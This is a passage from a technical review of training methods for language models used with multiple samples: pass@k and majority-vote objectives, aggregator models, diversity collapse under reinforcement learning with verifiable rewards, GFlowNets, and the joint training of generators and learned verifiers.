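Developers often follow supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which uses the model's failures but needs some successes to start from. Pass@k after fine-tuning can therefore matter even for a system that will answer only once. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) found that repeated passes over the fine-tuning data kept improving a model's scores while its loss on held-out examples rose, and proposed pass@k at large k as a better predictor of performance after reinforcement learning. Within one family of models, *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) found a correlation of −0.75 between pass@1 after fine-tuning and the best pass@10 during later reinforcement learning.

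In robot control, *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) found that the predictor works for comparing versions of a model with similar pass@1. But when one version comes from much earlier in training and has a lower pass@1, the better starting point can depend on the task and on how much reinforcement learning follows.

Ousherovitch and Tewari tried the N = 16 loss as preparation for ordinary GRPO, and final pass@1 rose from 4.06% to 5.56%. With only 100 test questions, that is one or two more problems solved. *TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger test with a related method. Without sampling, DCO has almost no effect on long worked solutions, because the probability of any exact text is tiny and w stays close to 1. TailSFT instead compares each example's loss with its loss before fine-tuning, and skips the examples in each batch that have improved most.

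On OLMo-3 7B, an open model, this raised pass@16 by up to 16.8 points on coding and 3.1 on mathematics, though pass@16 did not improve on one of the mathematics tests. Pass@1 after fine-tuning changed little on most tests, but after the same GRPO training it was up to 3.9 points higher than with standard fine-tuning.

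## Training for a vote or a combined answer

The methods described so far assume that one good candidate is enough, because the selector will pick it. In a majority vote, a right answer that appears only once among nine samples usually loses. If a prompt has only two possible answers, the right one wins a nine-sample vote 73% of the time when each sample has a 60% chance of being right, but only 27% of the time when that chance is 40%. With an exact checker this difference hardly matters, since pass@9 is about 99% or more in both cases.

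An unsure model should also behave in opposite ways for the two selectors. In the earlier example, three answers had beliefs of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the best generator for an exact checker and eight samples spread its probability over all three. Spreading cannot help in a vote, because each vote has one winner, and the chance that the winner is right is a weighted average of the three beliefs, which cannot exceed 0.6. A generator reaches 0.6 by always giving the first answer, however many samples the system draws, so the best generator for a vote is the same as the best one for a single sample.

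### When one more vote matters

With two possible answers and nine samples, the right answer needs five votes. Changing one sample from wrong to right changes the result only if the other eight are split four to four. This has probability C(8, 4) × p⁴(1 − p)⁴, and any of the nine samples could be the deciding one, so the gradient is

9 × C(8, 4) × p⁴(1 − p)⁴ × ∇p

The pass@k gradient has the same structure, except that there a sample matters only when all the others fail. If the right answer needs v votes out of N, the weight is

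N × C(N − 1, v − 1) × p^(v−1) × (1 − p)^(N−v)

The weight is highest at p = (v − 1)/(N − 1), close to the share of votes needed to win. Setting v = 1 gives the pass@N weight.

| p | Vote of 9 is right | pass@9 | Voting weight | Pass@9 weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 61% | 0.04 | 3.9 |
| 0.4 | 27% | 99% | 2.1 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 99.8% | 2.5 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 | 73% | nearly 100% | 2.1 | 0.006 |
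| 0.9 | 99.9% | nearly 100% | 0.04 | 0.00000009 |

With more than two possible answers, the number of votes the right answer needs to win depends on how the wrong votes are spread. When the right answer has probability p = 0.4, it wins 27% of the time against a single wrong answer with probability 0.6, but 74% of the time against six wrong answers with probability 0.1 each, if ties are broken at random. A generator can therefore do better in a vote without being right more often if its mistakes are more varied.

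Ousherovitch and Tewari derive exactly how each answer's probability affects the chance that a vote over N samples is correct. The derivative of this chance with respect to a given answer's probability is N times the chance that the right answer wins when one vote is guaranteed to go to that given answer. The right answer is least likely to win when the guaranteed vote goes to its strongest rival, so taking probability from that rival helps most.

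Their training method simplifies this by treating v as known, and in reinforcement learning they estimate it from the samples. If the most common wrong answer appears three times in eight samples, the right answer needs four votes. The estimate helps early in training, when p is low and the weight for a strict majority would be almost zero. If the wrong answers are scattered, v is small and the weight peaks at a lower p. The simplification leaves the wrong answers' terms out of the gradient, which overstated the signal by an average of 24% in a test on 81 problems with N = 8.

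Supervised fine-tuning requires choosing v in advance. The loss is the negative logarithm of the chance of winning, so the weight is divided by that chance and multiplied by p. The resulting weight approaches v as p approaches zero, so the hardest examples count most and the weights can become very large. For N = 64 and a threshold of 40%, v is 26, and a very hard example counts 26 times as much as in ordinary fine-tuning.

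### Results with majority voting

Tang and colleagues use the same leave-one-out credit for votes as for pass@k. A sample's credit is the result of the vote with it minus the result without it, which can be nonzero only when the vote is close. If the right answer leads by five votes to four, removing one of the five leaves a tie, so those five samples can have nonzero credit. If it leads by seven to two, removing any one sample leaves the result unchanged, so every sample's credit is zero.

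They trained an 8B Llama model on MATH with four samples per prompt. On the training problems, the voting method was slightly better than ordinary training in single-sample and vote accuracy. It was slightly worse on the test problems, but the biased version, which subtracts the average advantage, was slightly better once the model had moved far from its starting point. On the harder HARP problems, the 8B model improved modestly and the 70B model hardly improved. By contrast, the pass@k version of the method had produced large gains on programming problems.

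Ousherovitch and Tewari found small but more consistent gains when they fine-tuned Mistral 7B on the three easier levels of MATH, this time with worked solutions. The table shows vote accuracy.

| Training loss | 1 sample | 8 samples | 16 samples | 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 21.9% | 23.3% | 23.6% | 23.9% |
| Vote, N = 8 | 22.2% | 24.8% | 25.4% | 25.7% |
| Vote, N = 16 | 22.4% | 25.2% | 25.9% | 26.2% |
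| Vote, N = 64 | 21.4% | 23.7% | 24.2% | 24.9% |

At the number of samples assumed in training, the gains were 1.5, 2.3 and 1.0 points, with standard errors of about two points each. The model trained for 16 votes was the best even with 64 votes. For N = 64, a threshold of 25% of the votes made the model worse than ordinary fine-tuning, while a threshold of 40% made it better. The best thresholds for N = 8 and N = 16 were 33% and 25%. Since the researchers picked the best of several thresholds for each model, part of the gain may come from that choice.

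It is also unclear how much the weighting contributed, because p was again the probability of the whole solution, which gives almost every example the same weight.

Their reinforcement learning runs for votes estimated v from eight samples per prompt. Training for four votes raised four-vote accuracy from 14.4% to 15.0%, and training for eight raised eight-vote accuracy from 17.6% to 18.1%. The largest difference was at 16 votes, where the model trained for four votes scored 23.0% and the ordinary model scored 19.2%. Even that difference could be due to chance, because the standard errors were almost two percentage points.

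One small experiment tried to weaken rival wrong answers directly by sampling four alternative tokens at each step of a supplied solution and training the model to score them lower than the correct token. Single-sample accuracy fell from 12.9% to 12.5%, but the accuracy of a 64-sample vote rose from 16.2% to 18.2%. The theory predicts this pattern when wrong answers become weaker rivals.

Voting objectives probably improve on ordinary training less than pass@k objectives do, because ordinary training already concentrates probability on the most likely answer, as voting requires.

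### Models that combine candidates

A vote uses only the candidates' final answers, not their reasoning. An aggregator is a model that reads all the candidates and writes its own answer, which may or may not match one of theirs. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, used reinforcement learning to train an aggregator called AggLM. It reads eight solutions to a math problem and receives a reward of 1 if its final answer is right. In the main experiments, the aggregator and the generator started from the same 1.7B Qwen3 model, and the generator stayed fixed.

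The table gives accuracy on AIME and on HMMT, a tournament run by Harvard and MIT students. Each contest has 30 problems.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 50.9% | 35.7% | 22.5% | 22.8% |
| Best-of-8, 72B verifier | 56.6% | 40.4% | 29.6% | 22.0% |
| Majority vote of 8 | 67.9% | 45.9% | 29.0% | 26.7% |
| Untrained aggregator | 63.6% | 44.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
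| AggLM | 70.7% | 50.0% | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| pass@8 | 76.5% | 61.4% | 36.7% | 44.3% |

AggLM's advantage over voting was largest when few candidates agreed, and it disappeared when most did. Its accuracy depended on the mix of training examples. Zhao and colleagues called a set of eight candidates hard if its majority answer was wrong, and easy otherwise. Training on hard sets alone gave 46.1% on AIME 2025, little better than no training, because the aggregator rarely earned a reward. Adding every easy set gave 46.7%, because the aggregator could then get most examples right by agreeing with the majority. Adding one easy set for every two hard ones gave the 50.0% in the table.

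Aggregation can also run in rounds. *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that keeps a pool of 16 solutions. In each round, the model writes 16 new solutions, each after reading four chosen at random from the pool. Ten rounds raised a 4B Qwen3 model's score on AIME 2025 from 43.9% to 73.2%, compared with 68.3% for a majority vote over the same number of generated solutions. The method also works for programs.

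After ordinary reinforcement learning on solving problems directly, the model did worse with aggregation than the untrained model on four of five sets of tasks. Venkatraman and colleagues then mixed in prompts containing a problem and four candidate solutions. The resulting model beat the ordinarily trained one on all five sets, and the untrained one on every set except AIME 2025. It also improved on programming, which was not in the training data. Because the same model generates and aggregates, the experiment does not show which skill the ordinary training damaged.

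### Partial work

An aggregator can use a candidate that is only partly right. Suppose a problem has two parts, and a generator gets each right 30% of the time, independently. A whole solution is right 9% of the time, and pass@4 is 31%. An aggregator that always recognises a correct part needs only one correct version of each part among the four candidates, so it succeeds 58% of the time. A second generator gets both parts right 12% of the time and otherwise gets both wrong. Its pass@4 is 40%, and the aggregator cannot improve on that because the failed candidates contain no correct parts. Pass@4 training favours the second generator, although the aggregator succeeds more often with the first.

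It is uncertain how often real aggregators build a right solution entirely from wrong ones. Zhao and colleagues and Venkatraman and colleagues both argue that wrong solutions can contain useful steps. But in Venkatraman and colleagues' experiments, the share of problems with at least one right answer in the pool stayed roughly stable over the rounds on mathematics and fell by 6% to 8% on programming. That share should have risen if the model had often built right solutions entirely from wrong ones. Most of the improvement seems to have come from right answers spreading through the pool.

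Neither project rewarded the generator for producing candidates that combine well. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) comes closer with ParaGator, which trains one model as both a generator, using pass@k, and an aggregator, using pass@1. The aggregator trains on the current generator's outputs, and pass@k encourages the generator to vary its solutions. The paper reports better results than existing parallel methods on competition mathematics and science. However, pass@k gives no credit to a set of partly right candidates.

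The leave-one-out formula of Tang and colleagues could provide that credit, because it applies to any way of combining k samples. Each candidate's credit would be the aggregator's score with that candidate included minus its score without it, so two candidates that each supply a half the other lacks would both earn credit. This would require one extra run of the aggregator for each candidate.

Bad candidates can also do more harm than with an exact checker, which rejects them. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026), an open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters aggregated programs over ten rounds. Increasing the pool from 8 to 128 candidates lowered final accuracy by six points. The model occasionally tried to call a tool instead of writing a program, and in later rounds it copied this mistake from earlier candidates. Scoring the candidates and passing on only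 the better half limited the problem.

### Using one selector after training for another

Tang and colleagues, like Ousherovitch and Tewari, evaluated their pass@k-trained models on pass@k and their vote-trained models on votes, so we can only infer how a model trained for one selector would perform with the other. The closest measurement is the small drop in pass@1 after fine-tuning for pass@64, which would tend to hurt a vote. But if the wrong answers also became more scattered, a vote could suffer less or even improve.

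The example with three answers illustrates the possible loss. The generator that is best for eight samples and an exact checker succeeds 97% of the time with that checker, but only 42% of the time with a vote over eight samples. A generator that always gives the first answer would score 60% with either selector. With many more samples in the vote, the generator that is best for the checker would also approach 60%, because the first answer is still its most common one.

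The weights imply a similar problem on individual prompts. Training for 64 candidates and an exact checker almost stops increasing p once it reaches 0.1. If one wrong answer to that prompt has a probability of 0.3, a large vote will almost always choose it. Conversely, training for a strict majority almost ignores a prompt with p = 0.01, though a small increase in p would greatly help a system with an exact checker and 64 samples.

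## What training does to the variety of candidates

Ordinary RLVR rewards each sample separately, so it does not reward a generator for keeping more than one way of solving a problem. If training narrows the generator's answers enough, pass@1 rises while pass@k at large k falls, a pattern known as diversity collapse.

### Base models that overtake their trained versions

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR. It tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics, and other models on code and visual problems. Both versions of each model had the same prompts and sampling settings, with up to 1,024 samples per problem. The trained versions did better at k = 1, but the originals overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate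 science and mathematics problems, the original 32B model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128.

To follow the change during training, they trained a 7B model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others and on MATH:

| Training steps | Competition pass@1 | Competition pass@256 | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
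| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The first 150 steps produced most of the improvement in pass@1 with almost no loss of coverage. On the competition problems, the next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points but lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points.

With hundreds of attempts, a model might reach the right number through wrong reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's successful solutions to 25 school problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The results on code followed the same pattern, and lucky guesses are unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests.

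Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model's existing solutions more frequent but doesn't teach it new ones. On AIME 2024, the trained 7B model solved 19 problems at least once, all among the 23 that the base model solved. The base model also gave the trained model's solutions a high average probability per token. By contrast, a model that learned from a stronger model's written solutions beat its base model at both small and large k.

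The evidence from token probabilities is weak because it comes from only two problems, and because a high average can hide a few decisive tokens that the base model would almost never produce. Pass@k also has a limitation as a measure of what a model can do. If a solution takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, about one sample in a million succeeds. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95%, 36% of samples succeed. The base model could produce that solution in principle, but no practical system would find it.

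*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a middle position in which reinforcement learning sharpens what a model already does well but may unlock new behaviour near the edge of its competence. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the limit on new behaviour to the standard procedure, which has no success to reinforce when every sample for a problem is wrong.

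### Testing the crossover

An apparent crossing of two pass@k curves can also be noise. Estimates at neighbouring values of k reuse the same samples, so they rise and fall together, and separate error bars at each k cannot establish that the curves cross. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, compared models prompt by prompt, using a confidence band that covers all values of k together. A crossing counted only if there was evidence that the trained model was ahead at some small k and behind at some larger one. Yang tested nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, at common length limits. Only one met this standard, narrowly, and it failed after a correction for the number of models tested.

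The length limit alone could change whether the curves crossed. For one 1.5B model with a limit of 8,000 tokens, the base version hit the limit in 30.6% of its answers and the trained version in 12.2%, and the curves did not cross. At 32,000 tokens, these figures were 5.6% and 0.4%, and the curves crossed, meeting Yang's standard. The short limit had hidden the base model's advantage at large k because its unfinished answers counted as wrong.

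To avoid problems seen in training and reduce the effect of the length limit, Yang also tested four models on 1,060 new competition problems with a 32,000-token limit. Two 1.5B models gained 7.6 and 11.4 points at k = 1 but lost about 2 points at k = 128, falling behind their base model between 11 and 63 samples. Two 7B models showed no reliable loss, but they may still have lost coverage, because a thousand problems are often too few to detect a small loss. Yang therefore used 3,000 problems for a separate set of controlled runs. In those runs, four versions of a 1.5B model trained with GRPO fell behind at about 200 samples and stayed behind up to 4,096.

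Training therefore does reduce coverage in some models, but the loss is smaller and less general than it appeared in the original graphs. For a system that draws eight candidates, the trained version was still better in all four comparisons on the new problems.

Yang traced the losses to a small group of prompts. The base model solved two AIME problems equally often, in 14 of 128 attempts each. After training, one version solved the first problem 105 times and never solved the second. Results on hard prompts improved on average, but on 2% to 3% of the prompts that the base model had solved, the trained model kept repeating one wrong answer. It usually failed to recover even when Yang started it with as many as 4,096 tokens of a correct solution.

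According to Yang, the outcome depends on how the base model's errors are spread. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 11%, and training sharpens the model by squaring every probability and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The right answer falls to 1.5% if a single wrong answer has the other 89%, but rises to 58% if 89 wrong answers have 1% each. The reward also raises the right answer's probability, but sharpening can outweigh this when one wrong answer dominates.

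### Narrowing during supervised fine-tuning

A generator may lose variety before reinforcement learning begins, through repeated passes over the data as well as the overconfidence described earlier. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models for ten passes on rewritten school and competition problems, and found that the models' solutions to a problem converged on a single line of reasoning. Pass@1 kept rising, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier. An earlier account of the work, *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, reports that later reinforcement learning did not restore the lost coverage.

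The effect on pass@k depends on how success is distributed over prompts. If p is 0.5 on every prompt, pass@4 is 94%. If p is 0.9 on half of them and 0.1 on the rest, pass@1 is still 50%, but pass@4 is only 67%. Dang and colleagues express this as a bound:

average pass@k ≤ 1 − [(1 − m)² + V]^(k/2)

where m is the average of p over the prompts and V is its variance. The bound is exact at k = 2. Fine-tuning raised m, which helps, but it also pushed prompts towards always right or always wrong, which raises V. Raising the sampling temperature did the reverse, making the success rates more even but lowering their average.

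Their repair is to average the weights of two versions of the model:

new weights = ½ × (weights after the first pass) + ½ × (weights after the last pass)

The averaged model had a higher pass@1 than the last version and a higher pass@k than the early one. On MATH problems, its advantage over the last version was 5% to 7% when a vote or a learned verifier chose the answer, so the extra variety also helped imperfect selectors. The averaged model improved faster under later reinforcement learning, and it takes no extra compute to run. The collapse that averaging repairs was milder in a 7B model trained on a broad collection of long solutions, where pass@k still grew, but more slowly.

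### How equally good solutions disappear

Dang and colleagues also proved that reinforcement learning can eliminate variety even among equally successful strategies. They considered a model with several such strategies and one bad one. Each time the model samples a good strategy, the update makes the model more likely to sample it again. Without a penalty for moving away from the original model, the probabilities are certain to converge on a single strategy. With the penalty, the good strategies keep their original proportions at convergence, so training preserves variety but cannot add any.

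Real training draws few samples, so chance matters more. In *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026) simulated two groups of correct answers that began with equal probability and earned equal reward. The groups' probabilities drifted apart, generally faster with 8 samples per update than with 32. In a larger set of 900 runs, 92% reached a point where one group would appear less than once per update on average, and only 2.6% of those recovered within the next 200 updates. These runs included a weak penalty for moving away from the original model, so the proportions that theory predicts at convergence may offer little protection against losing a group during training.

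### Overtraining

This feedback occurs in every update, including those that make the model much better. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, try to identify the point after which training only narrows the variety of answers. Suppose training draws eight answers to a problem and one is right. The natural estimate of p is 1/8, which gives a pass@256 within about one part in 10^15 of 1. Further training on the problem can raise pass@1 but can barely raise pass@256. There is still much room to raise pass@256 only on problems where none of the eight answers is right.

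The estimate from eight samples is rough, but accounting for this changes little. If every value of p is equally plausible beforehand, a small increase in p is worth about 32 times as much for a problem with no successes as for one with a single success. The group with no successes also contains many problems that 256 attempts would already solve, since a problem with a pass@256 of 99% still has no successes in eight samples 87% of the time.

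The calculation explains why the extra updates don't help, but not why they do harm. Pass@k on a problem rises with p, so any harm must reach other problems through the shared parameters. An approach reinforced on easy problems would displace the rarer approaches that hard ones need. Whether this happens has to be tested by experiment.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained a 7B Qwen model on MATH for 20 epochs. Between the fifth epoch and the last, average pass@1 on two harder sets of problems rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Over the whole run, the share of training problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts grew from 16% to 64%.

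They then repeated the training, each time updating the model only on problems with a particular number of correct sampled answers. Training only on problems with no correct samples raised pass@256 on difficult problems above the base model's. Training only on problems with more correct samples lowered it, and the decline grew with the number of correct samples. When every sampled answer was wrong, the updates could only make those answers less likely, which may be enough to weaken a dominant wrong answer of the kind Yang found.

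The base model solved 711 of 976 test problems at least once in 256 attempts. After ordinary training, it solved 38 of the 265 problems it had missed but no longer solved 152 of the 711. The losses are better established than the gains. A change between five successes and none is unlikely to be chance, and 32 of the lost problems had at least five successes before training, while only three of the gained problems had at least five afterwards. The experiment supports the claim that a falling pass@256 can hide new successes, but few of the new successes it found are certain.

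Their own method weights each problem by its expected contribution to pass@k, skips problems with four or more successes in eight attempts, and reduces the reward for right answers. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, it raised pass@1 from 28.5% to 37.1% and left pass@256 at 78.5%, while a standard policy gradient reduced pass@256 to 68.7%. GRPO reached a higher pass@1 of 39.6%. Stopping a related method after five passes instead of 20 also preserved much of the coverage. All these results come from single runs on one training set.

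### Wording, method and final answer

Candidates can vary in wording, method or final answer. Two solutions for the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100 might word the same calculation differently. One might add the numbers in pairs while the other uses a formula, or they might end with different totals. Rewording a wrong argument doesn't give an exact checker a correct solution to find. When the selector is a vote, a second method adds nothing if it reaches the same final answer as the first.

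Dang and colleagues found that solutions became less varied during fine-tuning on three measures: the share of distinct final answers, the share of distinct sequences of arithmetic operations, and the similarity in meaning between solutions. They also calculated the success rate on school problems if the system submitted the model's most probable final answers without repeating any. It would rise from 57% to 76% with two attempts and from 67% to 83% with four, because ordinary sampling used many of its attempts on answers it had already given.

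Making a model's wording more random doesn't necessarily bring back methods it lost in training. Yue and colleagues raised the temperature of a trained model until its entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens, matched the base model's. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's.

Pass@k training rewards variety only when it leads to success. Varying the wording of a correct answer does not raise the reward, and Yu argued that continuing to produce a second correct solution does not either. A mixture of methods or final answers raises the reward only when the model cannot predict which one will work. A developer who wants several working programs to compare, or several valid proofs, has to reward that variety separately.

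### Rewarding variety directly

The simplest way to reward variety directly is an entropy bonus, which adds a multiple of the model's entropy to the objective. Entropy rises when the model finds new methods, but also when it rephrases sentences or writes nonsense, so some versions apply the bonus only to successful answers. Another approach gives correct answers a larger reward the less likely the model was to produce them. A third scores whole sets of answers and rewards each one for how much it differs in meaning from the rest.

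Li, Galhotra and Cardie compared these methods on two small Qwen2.5 models trained on MATH, averaging the results over six sets of problems. The table shows the results for the 1.5B model. Higher numbers in the last three columns mean more variety.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@8 | Equations | Wording | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.7% | 59.9% | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.076 |
| GRPO | 37.9% | 60.2% | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.055 |
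| Entropy bonus on successful answers | 38.5% | 59.1% | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.074 |
| Reward for unlikely right answers | 23.8% | 56.5% | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.098 |
| Reward for varied sets | 33.0% | 56.4% | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.206 |
| Adaptive replay | 41.2% | 61.1% | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.064 |

GRPO reduced all three kinds of variety and still slightly improved pass@8, so the variety it removed was of little use to a system with eight candidates. The reward for varied sets greatly increased variety but lowered accuracy. The reward for unlikely answers increased variety in meaning but produced fewer distinct equations than GRPO. The entropy bonus worked tolerably on this model, but on the 0.5B model it reduced pass@8 from 44.2% to 18.9% while making almost every equation unique.

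Adaptive replay, their own method, starts from the fact that no reward can revive a solution the model has stopped sampling. Before training, it draws 128 answers per problem from the base model and stores up to three correct ones that differ most in meaning. During training, it calculates b, the average amount by which the log-probability of a stored solution's tokens has fallen since the start. Each stored solution then gets supervised training with weight

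max(0, 1 − e^(−b))

A stored solution gets no weight if it has become more likely, and a weight close to 1 if it has become much less likely. A second weight concentrates the correction on the tokens that lost the most probability. Replaying every stored solution at full strength preserved more variety but kept the model so close to its starting point that pass@1 reached only 38.5%.

The gain in coverage is less certain than it looks in the table. Replay beat GRPO by 0.9 points on pass@8, and nearly all of that came from solving two more problems in a set of 40. Replay also cannot recover a method that was missing from the stored samples, and it stores nothing for problems the base model never solved.

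Polychromic objectives reward success and variety together. In Poly-EPO, a 2026 method, another language model groups the answers by strategy, and a set of answers scores

(share of answers that are right) × (number of strategies ÷ number of answers)

or zero if there is only one strategy. Four right answers using two strategies score 0.5, the same as two right and two wrong answers using four strategies. A wrong answer can therefore earn credit for bringing a new strategy into a successful set, which encourages exploration. But if a problem has only one sensible method, four right answers that all use it score nothing.

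The original work reported better coverage on mathematics. A student replicated it on programming problems with a 4B model and found no clear gain after 250 steps. Pass@1 was 21% for both Poly-EPO and GRPO. Pass@256 was 62% for Poly-EPO and 60% for GRPO, a difference well within the noise. The number of strategies among correct answers had begun to rise after about 200 steps. The original training ran for 850 steps with four times as many problems per step, so the replication used only about 7% as much data and provides little evidence about longer training. The student also had to switch to a stronger judge model because a small one sorted programs by trivial details such as variable names.

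### GFlowNets

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, change the training target instead of adding a bonus for variety. Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues introduced them in 2021 for problems such as drug design, where a quick score guides the search before a slower, more reliable screen. A GFlowNet learns to produce each object with probability proportional to its reward, so an object with half the reward of another should appear half as often.

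The method treats reward as water flowing through a network of partly built objects. Suppose the first step can be A or B. A leads to objects with rewards of 3 and 1, and B leads to one with a reward of 4. The flow through each first step is 4, so the generator chooses A and B equally often. After A, it chooses the object worth 3 three times as often as the one worth 1. The three objects therefore have probabilities of 3/8, 1/8 and 4/8, in proportion to their rewards. When several routes lead to the same object, as when a program can add the parts of a molecule in different orders, their flows must add up to its reward. This prevents the generator from favouring molecules just because there are more ways to build them.

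A text has only one route, since a language model writes it from left to right. The condition is then Z × π(y|x) = R(x, y), where R is the reward and Z is the total reward of all possible answers. One way to train the model is to minimise

(log Z + log π(y|x) − log R(x, y))²

while also learning Z. Unlike an ordinary policy gradient, this loss pushes an answer's probability down when it is too high for its reward, even if the answer is good. It can also learn from stored answers that the current model would rarely sample.

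Variety of this kind protects against mistakes in the first score. Suppose two families of molecules have scores of 1.0 and 0.9, and a later laboratory test rejects each family independently with probability 30%. A generator that maximises the score produces only the first family, so all eight of its candidates fail together 30% of the time. A generator that samples in proportion to the score almost always includes both families among its eight candidates, so all eight fail together only about 9% of the time.

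Proportional sampling works badly when mediocre objects far outnumber good ones. If a thousand objects have a reward of 1 and a million have a reward of 0.01, about 91% of samples will be mediocre. Squaring the rewards reduces this to about 9%, but the developer has to choose the power, and a high power concentrates samples on the highest-reward objects, which the method was meant to avoid.

Right-or-wrong rewards need a further change, because sampling in proportion to them would make every correct text equally likely, however long or strange. Multiplying the reward by the base model's probability of the text fixes this by making the target the base model's distribution restricted to correct answers. A generator that matched this target would always be right while using correct methods in the same proportions as the base model, which ordinary RLVR does not achieve.

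## Training the generator and the verifier separately or together

Most methods described so far take the selector as given. A learned verifier also has to be trained, usually on answers that a generator wrote. As the generator changes, its mistakes change too, and the verifier may miss the new ones. Developers therefore have to decide whether to train the two separately, in turns or at the same time.

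### A separate verifier for school mathematics

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced the GSM8K problems and used GPT-3 models for both roles. Their procedure had three steps:

1. Fine-tune the generator for two passes over 7,500 training problems.
2. Sample 100 solutions to each problem and label each one by whether its final answer is right.
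3. Train a second model for one pass to predict those labels.

Cobbe and colleagues stopped training the generator early to avoid the overconfidence described above. With more passes over the training data, its single-answer accuracy kept rising, but pass@100 peaked within the first few passes and then fell sharply. Keeping the generator and verifier separate also limited how much the generator trained, although the team thought one model could in principle do both jobs.

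Choosing the highest-scoring of 100 solutions improved accuracy about as much as making the model 30 times larger. The benefit appeared only with enough training problems. With too few, the verifier probably memorised the right answers before it learned to recognise correct reasoning. The labels were also imperfect, because a solution that reached the right number through flawed reasoning counted as correct. Later methods such as *V-STaR* (2024) also train the verifier on sampled solutions labelled right or wrong.

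### When checking is easier than producing

A verifier no larger than the generator can still be useful, because checking an answer often takes less work than finding it. Finding the factors of 8,633 by hand takes many trial divisions, but one multiplication confirms that 89 × 97 is right. A verifier can also use the whole solution, while the generator had to choose each step before the later ones were written.

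Checking a solution is not always easier than generating one. If a solution gives only a final number, the verifier may have to solve the problem again. The verifier may also misread the task in the same way as the generator. In the earlier task of summing the odd numbers in even positions, a model that counts positions from one would write the wrong program and then approve it when acting as the verifier.

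Models that haven't been trained to verify answers approve far too many of them. In *CoVerRL*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) had a 7B Qwen2.5 model judge its own answers. On MATH, 54.0% of its verdicts were right, slightly more than the 50.1% it would have got right by approving every answer. On AIME 2024, only 12.9% of its verdicts were right, though it could have been right about 95% of the time by rejecting every answer.

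Even trained verifiers may not check very deeply. Cobbe and colleagues found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, and suggested that the verifier was relying on coarse clues. Li, Shan and colleagues found that a verifier's advantage over a majority vote depended on how much the samples agreed. Its lead peaked at more than five percentage points, on problems where the samples disagreed most. It had almost no advantage at moderate levels of agreement, and none where most samples agreed, because the vote was already reliable there.

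### How a verifier falls behind

In the earlier best-of-N example, half of a generator's answers were right and 5% were wrong but scored highly. A verifier that approves both groups and rejects the rest catches 90% of the wrong answers. Now suppose training rewards approval until the generator produces only approved answers, with the same ratio of right to wrong as the approved answers had before. About 91% of its answers are then right, but the unchanged verifier catches none of the wrong ones.

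Developers have tried four arrangements, which can overlap:

| Arrangement | What the verifier trains on | How it falls behind |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen verifier | Answers from an early generator | It never trains on later mistakes |
| Alternating updates | Answers from the latest generator, in turns | It lags by one phase |
| One model in both roles | Its own current answers | It shares the generator's errors and can become too lenient |
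| Opposed roles | Honest solutions and wrong ones written to fool it | It trains only on tricks that earlier rounds found |

Freezing the verifier is the simplest option, and Chow and colleagues did this in their best-of-N training. It can cause problems when the verifier helps decide which answers count as right. In Li, Shan and colleagues' method, one model both generates and verifies answers. If fewer than 40% of its samples agree, the verifier decides which answer to reward. If at least 60% agree, the majority answer is used as a label to train the verifier.

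They compared this with a version whose verifier was frozen at the start. On AIME 2025, freezing the verifier lowered a 4B model's pass@1 from 18.2% to 9.8% and its pass@16 from 47.0% to 28.8%. Before any training, the model had scored 7.8% and 31.6%, so freezing removed most of the gain in pass@1 and all of the gain in pass@16. AIME is a small test, but freezing lowered results on the other four benchmarks too.

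Pan and colleagues found a similar loss in a system that revises answers its verifier rejects. When the verifier kept training, a 1.7B model scored 69.0% on MATH at the first attempt and 71.9% after revision. When the verifier was frozen, the model scored 64.6% both before and after revision.

### A verifier that gives feedback

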